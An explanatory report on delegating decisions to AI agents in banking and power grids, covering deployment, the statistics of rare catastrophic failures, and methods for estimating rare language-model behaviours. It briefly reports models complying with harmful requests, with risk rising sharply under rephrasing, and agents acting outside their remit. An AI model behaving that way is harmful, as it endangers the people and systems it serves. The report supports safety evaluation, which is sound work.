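# AI agents in financial systems and power grids: rare failures, the pressure to delegate and the reliability required

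## What decisions are being handed to AI agents in finance and energy?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools and with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The tools are other programs that the agent can call, such as a database, a pricing model, a payment interface or a simulator of the power grid. Banks, trading firms, grid operators and utilities have relied on automation for decades, and some are now trying agents on work that staff used to do. That work includes operational decisions, which change how a system runs, such as releasing a payment, placing an order or telling a power plant to produce more.

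Errors in finance and energy spread quickly. Money that a bank sends to the wrong account may be gone within seconds, and a wrong instruction to a power plant can overload lines far away. An agent may handle ordinary days well and still carry a small risk of a rare failure, meaning one too infrequent to show up in ordinary testing. Such failures matter here when they cause very large damage. They are most worrying under stress, such as during a market panic or several simultaneous grid outages, when past data are thin and errors do the most damage. An institution's exposure to this risk depends on which decisions it hands over and who can still stop them.

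### How an agent differs from older automation

A fixed trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a trader sets it to sell 100,000 shares by the close, it might sell some every few minutes in proportion to market volume. It will keep selling after bad news about the company unless one of its rules covers that case. An optimiser searches for the best solution to a problem someone else has defined. Grid operators use one called security-constrained economic dispatch, which finds the cheapest combination of power plant outputs that keeps transmission lines within their limits.

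A forecasting model turns data into a prediction but takes no action itself. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries, describes an example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In 2022, a regional bank's model flagged more than 95% of the bank's non-performing small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Staff then contacted the borrowers and worked out what to do, such as changing a repayment schedule.

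An agent can call any of these programs as a tool. It also chooses what to read, which tool to call and sometimes which problem to solve. Choosing the problem is the least familiar of these. Suppose a heat wave pushes up demand on a grid while one line is out for maintenance, and the optimiser reports that no combination of power plant outputs satisfies all the limits. The dispatcher, the licensed operator on duty, then has to change the problem, and might call the maintenance crew back, ask a large factory to cut its consumption, or let a line run above its normal rating for twenty minutes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, list changing the problem among the tasks that automation has never taken over. An agent would collect the outage schedule, the weather and the market data, decide which limit to relax, state a new problem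 and run the optimiser again. It would then turn the solution into a sequence of switching orders.

This limits what an institution can check in advance. Engineers can review an optimiser's objective and constraints. For a system trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), they can at least fix the list of permitted actions and freeze the trained model before testing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can't be frozen in the same way, because its behaviour on a given day depends on what it has just read, what it remembers from earlier sessions, which tools it has and which other agents it has passed work to. A test therefore covers a slightly different agent from the one that later runs.

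The language model also adds randomness to an agent's behaviour. In a worked example, the Financial Stability Board describes an agent that has a short, well-defined list of tasks and uses a language model to choose its next step. If the model's answer is faulty, the agent may repeat a task, do tasks in the wrong order or try to act outside its remit, even though each task is simple. An ordinary script with the same list would not vary in this way.

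The boundary between agents and scripts is not sharp, and the label "agent" is a poor guide to what a system does. A program that fills in a template and sends it to a solver is closer to a script, even if its supplier calls it an agent. A bank can also embed a language model in a rigid process where it only extracts figures from documents.

### Time scales on the power grid

Protective relays make the fastest decisions on a power grid. When lightning causes a short circuit on a transmission line, the relays detect the surge of current and open the circuit breakers at the ends of the line, typically within about a tenth of a second and without human involvement. Relays are part of a utility's operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor and operate physical equipment, which utilities isolate from their office networks. An AI agent with no path into these systems can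 still use weather reports and maintenance files to advise a dispatcher, but it cannot open a breaker.

Frequency control works over seconds. Alternating current runs at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America, and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. Controllers on generators and batteries sense the fall and raise output automatically.

Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant or storage unit produces in the coming minutes or hours. If demand is about to rise by 300 megawatts as the sun sets and people come home, the operator might tell a gas plant to add 200 megawatts and a battery to supply the other 100. Many operators repeat the calculation every five to fifteen minutes. Planning covers days or longer, and includes deciding which plants to start tomorrow and which lines to take out of service for repair.

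Dispatch and planning both have to respect the N-1 rule, under which a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. If a city draws its power over two parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts, the operator holds the total to 1,000 megawatts unless another source can make up the shortfall fast enough. Above that level, the failure of one line would shift the whole flow to the other and overload it. A plan that breaks the rule is hard to spot by eye, because a grid carrying 1,400 megawatts over those two lines shows normal readings everywhere until one of them fails.

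According to Zhang and colleagues, agents should not be used for protection or for the first, automatic stage of frequency control, because engineers need those controls to respond identically every time and agents' responses vary. They see agents as useful for decisions made over minutes to days, which people already make by combining information from several sources. Agents would therefore take over work from dispatchers and planners, while the relays would stay as they are. This division is sensible, but it protects the grid less than it may seem to, because the dispatch plan determines how much spare capacity the automatic controls have when something breaks. An error made without time pressure in the afternoon can cause an overload in the evening.

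### Time scales in finance

Decisions in finance span an even wider range of timescales. The fastest trading firms place buy and sell orders in millionths of a second, so a language model that needs a second or more to work through a request cannot compete with them at that task. It can make slower decisions, such as choosing the execution algorithm that places the orders, setting its parameters or deciding whether the firm should trade at all. These may take minutes or hours.

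Banks often have only seconds to decide whether to release a payment. European instant payments must reach the recipient within ten seconds, and the sender's bank usually needs the other side's cooperation to recover the money afterwards. The bank must block a suspicious payment before it leaves, so fraud decisions have to fit into the same window. Most of that work is applying rules and statistical scores that specialists prepared earlier. That preparation can take hours or days, and this is where agents are being used.

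Liquidity management means keeping enough cash and easily sold assets in the right accounts to meet obligations as they fall due. Throughout the day, a treasury desk decides when to send large payments, when to move money between accounts and how much to borrow overnight. Credit decisions take from a few minutes for a card application to several days for a business loan. A badly judged loan may look healthy for a year or more, whereas an order of the wrong size is obvious at once, though only after the trade has gone through.

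When a decision is made slowly, people have time to check it before it takes effect, but they may not have the information they need to check it well. For example, a supervisor reviewing an agent's loan proposals has plenty of time but doesn't yet know whether the borrowers will repay.

### Four degrees of delegation

Institutions can use the same agent with different degrees of delegation, and the table sets out four. Not all of the examples in the table are systems in use.

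| Degree | The agent's part | The person's part | Example in finance | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gathers and summarises information | Forms a view, decides and acts | Compares several hedging strategies for a trader | Summarises alarms after a fault |
| Recommends | Proposes a particular action | Judges the proposal and carries it out | Drafts a proposal for a business loan | Proposes a schedule of line repairs |
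| Acts after approval | Prepares the action in full and executes it once a person agrees | Approves or refuses | Submits a new fraud rule, which takes effect after sign-off | Sends out a revised dispatch plan after sign-off |
| Acts within limits | Executes on its own inside stated bounds | Sets the bounds, monitors and intervenes | Pays refunds below a fixed amount | Charges and discharges a battery within a set range |

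The bounds in the last row form the agent's operating envelope, the stated limits and conditions within which it may act and for which its reliability has been tested. Writing down a limit does not enforce it, so an institution may add an independent safety layer, a separate mechanism that blocks or limits harmful actions without relying on the agent's judgment. For example, a payment system might reject any transfer above a fixed sum.

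Both sectors use similar scales under other names. The Financial Stability Board uses "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves every decision and "human-on-the-loop" when a person steps in periodically or only when necessary. Zhang and colleagues sort grid applications by where the agent's output goes when it doesn't pass through a person first. They also give three criteria for choosing among these categories: how much information from different sources the decision needs, how hard an error is to reverse physically, and how long a person has to react. For example, they argue that a purely advisory agent would not work well for rescheduling power plants during the day, because a dispatcher would have to digest every proposal and act within a fifteen-minute cycle. They would have the agent prepare the plan and the dispatcher check it at set points.

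This difficulty remains when the dispatcher approves actions instead of taking them. A person who receives a finished plan with ten minutes to spare may have time to read it but not to test it. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. An arrangement officially classed as action after approval can therefore come close to action within limits, but without written limits.

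Zhang and colleagues describe another case, the virtual power plant, which does not fit easily into the table. It is a collection of small batteries, solar panels and flexible appliances that a company sells to the grid as if it were one plant. An agent running one would make binding commitments to other parties. Nobody can withdraw these once they are signed, so people can only audit them afterwards. Much the same is true of a released payment. Approval of such decisions is useful only if it comes before the commitment.

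Evidence from banking suggests that an institution can benefit from handing over only part of a job, at least outside the control room. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized commercial bank that built an assistant to extract data from loan documents, draft the credit narrative and point out risks, leaving the decision to the usual approvers. The time needed for a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. The assistant's data extraction was a little over 80% accurate, which is tolerable while a credit officer reads the result but would be alarming if the bank lent on the basis of that data alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that partial delegation does not work, because the steps of a dispatcher's work, from interpreting the goal to remembering what worked last time, depend on one another. They call an agent that performs only some of these steps "ineffective".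 In their view, a person may approve the work at some point in the process, but the agent has to run all of it. No experiment backs this argument.

### Deployment in finance by late 2026

In the most widely quoted survey of adoption, 52% of participating financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI, the industry's term for systems built from agents (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 2026). Reuters reported the figure in June alongside the Financial Stability Board's consultation, and said firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*).

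The figure includes pilots. Of the respondents, 29% were piloting agents and 23% had reached one of the two more mature stages, which the survey labels "Scaling" and "Transforming". The industry sample consisted of 352 firms worldwide, so the 23% corresponds to about 80 firms. The sample included 203 fintechs (young technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Adoption was 57% among the fintechs and 45% among the traditional institutions.

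Those firms are not representative of the financial system either. Participation was voluntary, the firms rated themselves, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that companies keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. A large bank whose failure would threaten other banks counts the same in the percentage as a start-up with a dozen staff. But the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the figure may well understate use at the end of 2026.

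The 52% also counts firms by stage of adoption, regardless of how much authority their agents have, so it can include both a firm whose agent sorts incoming documents and one whose agent moves money. The survey's wider results on AI of all kinds suggest that uses like document sorting are more common. Four of the five most frequent applications were back-office functions, led by process automation, which 79% of firms had at least at the pilot stage. Fraud detection stood at 57% and credit risk modelling at 54%. The survey also found that 63% of the firms run internal workflows on foundation models from outside suppliers. This raises the concern of correlated failure, in which several agents or safeguards fail together because they share a model, data, a supplier or a blind spot. It is also one sign of outsourcing pressure, the forces that push an institution to hand decisions to AI agents,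 often bought from outside suppliers, before the agents have been shown to be reliable.

The Financial Stability Board, drawing on surveys and industry discussions, reports a similar pattern. Banks are moving quickly to embed AI in operations and risk management, but remain "more cautious" about core financial decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with clients and markets. The Board attributes this caution to the higher risks and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its answer. It sees little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate a trading signal and then prepare the instructions for an order. Some large banks and brokers have given their traders research agents that compare hedging strategies using live market data. In the table's terms, these agents inform or recommend.

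Banks have given older forms of AI more authority than they have given agents in one respect. Despite the caution that the Board describes, several banks let statistical models approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. These models make decisions at scale, but each answers one fixed question from a defined set of inputs.

The most developed agent among the Board's case studies works on card and payment fraud at a large international bank. It runs continuously, looks for new patterns in transactions and in customers' use of the bank's digital channels, assesses how serious they are and writes detection rules to stop them. The bank's engineers built it in three months, on top of existing systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. Fraud analysts at the bank review and approve every new rule before it goes live. By the time of the report, the agent had helped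 to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier. The Board credits the agent with contributing to that fall, but the comparison does not separate the agent's effect from other changes at the bank or in criminals' behaviour.

This agent acts after approval, but an analyst approves each rule only once, and the bank's systems then apply it to millions of payments a day. A rule that wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand would stop thousands of customers' payments before anyone had checked a second case. The safeguard therefore depends on how well analysts can foresee a rule's effects, which the 20% figure does not measure.

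Customer service is where agents come closest to acting within limits. The Financial Stability Board writes that chatbots and virtual assistants can handle routine queries, payments and loan requests, and it describes one chatbot that works on its own until it detects a frustrated customer and alerts a member of staff. The sums in any one conversation are usually small. Firms in the Board's other examples are more cautious. One bars its new agent from all financial transactions until the firm has done further testing, and another keeps its agents away from financial accounts and customers. Interest in agents has continued to grow since the consultation. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Board cited this growth as one reason for strengthening its final guidance in October, which asks firms to define when an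 agent must seek human approval.

### Deployment in energy by late 2026

Energy companies use a good deal of AI but, so far, few agents. Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first. These tools don't operate equipment, and staff can compare a demand forecast with actual consumption a day later.

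Two of the largest American grid operators, ERCOT and PJM, have published accounts of their work on AI. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, writes in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that decision-support systems can give its control-room operators insights and recommendations in real time. That would be help of the first or second degree, with the operator still making the decision. PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, was cautious about its trials two years ago. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five requirements that a company must meet before it can deploy AI and keep it running, and concludes that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

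The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. It also funds tools to speed up interconnection studies, the engineering assessments that show whether the grid can safely take on a new power plant or a large customer. Engineers have time to check these studies, but an operator who receives real-time advice may have only minutes to weigh it.

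Agents in the full sense exist mainly as research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that such systems "remain rare in energy" and that the few prototypes act on a simulator. They name GridMind, a set of language-model agents for analysing and operating power systems, and Grid-Agent, in which several agents work together on grid control. These agents choose a measure, apply it to the simulated grid and examine the result. Researchers can repeat a dangerous situation in a simulator as often as they like, which they could not do on a real grid, but the agents encounter only the equipment faults and data errors that someone thought to include.

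On a live grid, agents would probably start with equipment whose errors are easy to contain. Zhang and colleagues list storage scheduling and automatic voltage control among the tasks suited to an agent that works within set limits, while people watch and take over if it exceeds them. Ordinary control software already does both jobs, so an agent would have to offer something more, such as taking account of a maintenance notice that the software cannot read.

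Poor record-keeping is also an obstacle. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace afterwards which inputs an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is a nuisance when the system only forecasts demand, but if an agent had changed a dispatch plan shortly before an outage, investigators could not tell whether it had received bad data, misread good data or followed an instruction that nobody at the utility had given.

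## How can good average performance hide a rare catastrophe?

Before an institution gives an agent more authority, it usually runs a pilot and compares the agent's results with those of its staff. A few weeks of work include plenty of frequent errors, so a pilot measures those well, but it gives almost no information about an error that happens once in several years, even when that error does more damage than all the others combined.

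### An invented example

Suppose a bank's payments staff make 10,000 decisions a day. They get 1% of them wrong, and an error costs €1,000 on average, so errors cost the bank €100,000 a day. An agent doing the same work gets only 0.1% wrong, which cuts the cost to €10,000 a day. But once in every 10 million decisions, on average, the agent does something the staff never do, such as sending a whole day's payments to the wrong accounts, and the bank loses €1 billion.

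Spread over 10 million decisions, €1 billion comes to €100 a decision, or €1 million a day. The agent's expected cost is therefore €1.01 million a day, about ten times the staff's.

A 90-day pilot covers 900,000 decisions. The chance that none of them is catastrophic is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^900,000, or about 91%. In about nine out of ten pilots, the bank would see errors fall by 90% and save €8.1 million, with no sign of the risk it had taken on. The first catastrophe would occur after 1,000 days on average, and by then the bank may have moved the staff who used to do the work.

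The agent's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. It is 99.9% with or without the catastrophe, which changes the error rate by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score and reports them separately.

The agent saves €90,000 a day on ordinary errors. For the bank to break even, a €1 billion loss could occur no more than once in about 111 million decisions, which is eleven times rarer than it is now. A bank that could not survive losing €1 billion should demand an even lower rate, because a good average would not help if the bank failed before the savings accumulated.

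### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each decision, and the decisions are independent of one another, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The value 3/n is a 95% upper limit because, if the true failure rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

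After a 90-day pilot with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/900,000, or one failure in 300,000 decisions. The pilot cannot rule out that rate, at which the bank would lose an average of €33 million a day. To support a claim of one failure in 10 million decisions, the bank needs 30 million decisions with no failures, which would take slightly more than eight years.

Even then, the agent in the example would probably not pass. With a true failure rate of one in 10 million, it would fail three times on average during those eight years and have only a 5% chance of no failures. To have a good chance of passing, an agent would need a true failure rate well below the claimed one.

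The same standard applies to people. If the bank's staff have worked at this pace for twenty years without a billion-euro loss, their record covers 73 million decisions and supports an upper limit of about one such loss in 24 million decisions. That is much stronger evidence than any pilot can provide, but it doesn't show that staff meet the break-even rate of one in 111 million. The bank trusts its staff partly for other reasons, such as knowing the kinds of mistakes people tend to make.

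Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. They calculate that this observer should give even odds that the program will run for as long again before its first failure. Someone who knew nothing else about an agent would thus have little reason to expect several years without failure after seeing only 90 such days.

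### Where the assumptions break down

The rule of three treats every decision as an independent trial. But payments often arrive in files, and an agent that misreads a file's format may get every payment in it wrong. If each file holds 100 payments that succeed or fail together, 30 million payments amount to only 300,000 trials. The clean record then supports an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the failure rate for any given payment, a hundred times higher than if each payment counted as a separate trial. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists such dependence among the main difficulties in analysing failure records from AI systems in use.

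The formula also applies only if the agent stays the same throughout the test. Pan and colleagues argue that when a team changes an agent's model, instructions, tools or workflow, the earlier evidence may no longer hold, and the team should retest whatever the change affects. A bank that switches to a new model every six months collects 1.8 million decisions on each version, enough to support a limit of one in 600,000, but never completes the eight-year test. It could carry over some of the old evidence if it had reason to believe that the new version fails in the same ways and no more often. Repairs raise the same problem because fixing one fault can introduce another.

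The most serious difficulty is that a test mostly samples ordinary days. Take an agent that helps to run a power grid. It fails once in 100,000 ordinary hours, but in one out of every ten hours under stress, such as when a storm has disabled several lines. One hour in 10,000 is a stress hour. The chance of a failure in a randomly chosen hour has two parts:

- ordinary hours: 0.9999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/100,000
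- stress hours: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

Half of all failures therefore happen in stress hours, which make up a ten-thousandth of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so it contains slightly less than one stress hour on average. Since a storm brings many such hours at once, most years contain none. Engineers who tested the agent for a quiet year would underestimate its overall failure rate by only a factor of two, but they would not learn that it was 10,000 times more likely to fail in a storm. If a failure under stress does fifty times as much damage as one in normal conditions, stress hours account for 98% of the expected damage.

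Engineers can observe rare failures sooner by testing the agent under simulated stress. A hundred stress hours in a simulator would produce about ten failures, while a hundred ordinary hours would almost certainly produce none. Engineers can then multiply the failure rate under stress by the frequency of stress to estimate how often stress will cause failures in practice. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, accelerated testing, for rare and severe failures. This method requires a realistic simulator and a good estimate of how often stress occurs. If stress occurs in one hour in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the agent's overall failure rate is more than five times as high.

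### When the largest losses dominate

The bank in the example faces only two sizes of loss. Real losses come in all sizes, and in some fields they are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger losses are rarer but still common enough to matter to the average. The table shows an invented case in which a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare. The last column gives the average number of losses of each size that a pilot of 900,000 decisions would contain.

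| Size of loss | Frequency | Expected cost per decision | Average number in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | €1 | 900 |
| €10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | €2 | 180 |
| €100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | €4 | 36 |
| €1 million | 1 in 125,000 | €8 | 7 |
| €10 million | 1 in 625,000 | €16 | 1.4 |
| €100 million | 1 in 3.1 million | €32 | 0.3 |
| €1 billion | 1 in 15.6 million | €64 | 0.06 |

The expected cost is €127 a decision, and the two largest sizes of loss account for three quarters of it. About seven in ten pilots would include no loss of either size. In those pilots, the bank would measure an average cost of around €31 a decision, and the figure would look trustworthy because it was based on more than a thousand recorded losses. More data of the same kind would not help much until one of the large losses occurred and the average jumped.

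The bank also cannot tell from the small losses how large the largest possible loss is. Adding one more row to the table, a €10 billion loss once in 78 million decisions, would add an average of €128 per decision and double the total. A bank can limit its largest loss by capping the sum that any one decision can move. Grid operators find it harder to limit theirs, because an overload can spread from one line to the next.

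### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, and it can make an error at any of them. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so almost one task in ten contains an error. At 99% per step, the agent completes only 37% of its tasks without an error. To keep the failure rate for the whole 100-step task at one in 10 million, it could make only one error in a billion steps.

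These figures apply when no errors are corrected. An agent can often fix a mistake when it rereads its work or gets an error message from a tool. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to one in 10,000 steps, and 99% of tasks succeed. Such corrections are why agents can finish long tasks at all. But the agent has to catch the error in time, and noticing a wrong account number after releasing the payment does not correct the error.

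Correlation between errors also changes the result. Suppose the agent misunderstands one task in a thousand at the outset and gets all 100 steps wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other tasks. Its average accuracy per step is still 99.9%, but it completes 99.9% of its tasks perfectly, up from 90.5% with independent errors. The agent is less likely to notice that a task has gone wrong, because each step is consistent with the one before. Two agents with the same accuracy per step can therefore pose very different risks if one makes many small slips and the other makes a few large mistakes.

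### The classic argument about the limits of testing

Engineers debated these problems long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that programs controlling aircraft and other life-critical equipment fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours. A single copy of a program that just met this requirement would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

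Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, and to extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time.

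The other way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. This calculation depends on independence, which testing cannot establish at such low rates. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure.

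Separately written versions of a program probably don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

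Using a second agent to check the first raises the same concern. If each agent misses one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, only one error in a million gets past both. If a shared blind spot accounts for just a tenth of each agent's misses, about one in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities.

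Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their conclusion. A system that makes decisions slowly, but that engineers can test quickly, may accumulate enough trials in a reasonable time. They had little hope for this exception because they were concerned with flight controls that process ten inputs a second. The agents that banks and grid operators are considering make decisions much more slowly. If a simulated decision takes ten seconds and the bank in the example runs 1,000 copies of its agent at once, it can collect 30 million decisions in three and a half days.

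For such agents, time is therefore no longer the main limit on testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If the marking program does not recognise a certain kind of disaster, 30 million clean results give no evidence that the agent avoids it. The simulated payments also have to resemble future ones, including those on days unlike any in the bank's records.

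### Evidence other than testing

Engineers have reasons to trust some systems without thousands of years of testing. A new bridge resembles older bridges, its designers understand the physics, and they build it to carry more weight than it will ever need to. Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how far similar reasons could support claims about software reliability.

They treated the question as one of updating beliefs. An engineer starts with some confidence in a program, based on its design and its makers, and testing raises or lowers that confidence. A short test cannot raise it by much. An engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe this before the test begins and needs other evidence to justify that belief.

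The developers' record is one kind of evidence that a system will be reliable. If a team has met its reliability target in all of its last ten projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed again is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is large when the target is one failure in 10 million. Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one of them alone, but that these claims are often still several orders of magnitude weaker than the most demanding uses require.

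In 2011 they put more weight on a different claim, that a program probably contains no relevant faults. If engineers can make a good case that a program is probably free of such faults, they don't need to estimate a tiny failure rate. This reasoning suits a short program that rejects any transfer above a fixed sum, since a reviewer can read all of it, but not an agent, which has no complete specification to check it against.

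Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what engineers can show. Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, as other writers had claimed. They hold that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much someone will pay for testing. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, went further in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also warned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These replies qualify the 1993 argument without overturning it. They show that a claim of extreme reliability needs strong evidence from outside the test, and such evidence is easier to find for simple programs than for agents.

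### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from each test of a language model. A model's answers vary, so a request that produces a safe answer once has some probability of producing a harmful one if repeated. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the request, or sometimes read it directly from the model's calculations. The test then shows how likely a failure was, even if none occurred.

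Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures that had not yet happened. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They collected requests designed to obtain, for example, instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and estimated the probability that the model would comply with each. The ten highest probabilities lie close to a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, and the researchers extended this line to estimate the worst case among many more requests. The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

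When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of worst-case tests, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. They also showed that risk can build up even when no single request is dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

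These forecasts extended at most a thousand times beyond the test data. They also assumed that future requests would resemble past ones, so they don't protect against the problem of stress hours. A trend fitted to ordinary payments predicts the worst outcome among many ordinary payments, but it may not hold in a market panic.

Another group of methods, called importance sampling, deliberately makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the increase. If testers alter a model so that it produces a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often, they can count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal signals while the models generated text. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than by simply repeating the test, and could estimate a probability of around one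 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Their results also show that testing a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording mattered even more. When another model rephrased one request without changing its meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to more than one in four. An agent that has safely handled one wording of an instruction millions of times may therefore still be unsafe when the wording changes.

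Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated far smaller probabilities. They retrained a copy of a model to make a chosen event more likely, then used the copy to estimate how often the original would produce it. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the original model would have to be run about 100 billion times to give an estimate with a standard error of 10%. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as this plain repetition, even with retraining included. With only 128 samples after retraining, 95% of the estimates for one model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Estimates this imprecise would still let a bank distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion.

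Yang and colleagues tested two small models, and their main events were artificial, such as whether a particular word fragment appeared in a short text. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. They also point out that if the altered model never produces one of the ways a failure can occur, the estimate may look stable and still be far too low, and that more computing power does not fix this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem in an older method that searches for inputs that trigger a failure. For the rarest failures, the search often finds none, and the estimate drops to zero.

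Both of these forms of importance sampling require access to a model's internal workings. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only its answers. Their method approaches a rare event in stages. It might find the most extreme tenth of the answers, then search among similar requests for the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. Four of these stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 requests, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers. But they generated the requests artificially, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also work in stages, repeatedly shifting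 effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. This improves on plain repetition without altering the model, but it uses the model's internal signals as a guide.

These methods suit payments and grid control in one respect, because an ordinary program can check whether an agent has paid the same invoice twice or proposed a dispatch plan that breaks the N-1 rule. Angell and colleagues had to use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and its judgments can be wrong. Someone still has to specify the failure first, so the methods can measure how often an agent makes a known kind of mistake but cannot discover an unknown kind.

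Estimates are harder to make for long tasks. In importance sampling, the correction for a whole text is the product of the corrections for each word fragment, so small discrepancies multiply until a few samples dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues worked with texts of up to 50 fragments, and Angell and colleagues with single answers. An agent may write many thousands of fragments during a task, and the replies from its tools affect what it writes next, so a bank that wanted such an estimate would have to simulate those tools as well. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, it would also need the supplier's help, because the bank has the tools and the realistic cases but only the supplier has access to the model's internal workings.

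## How reliable are AI agents when their reliability is measured?

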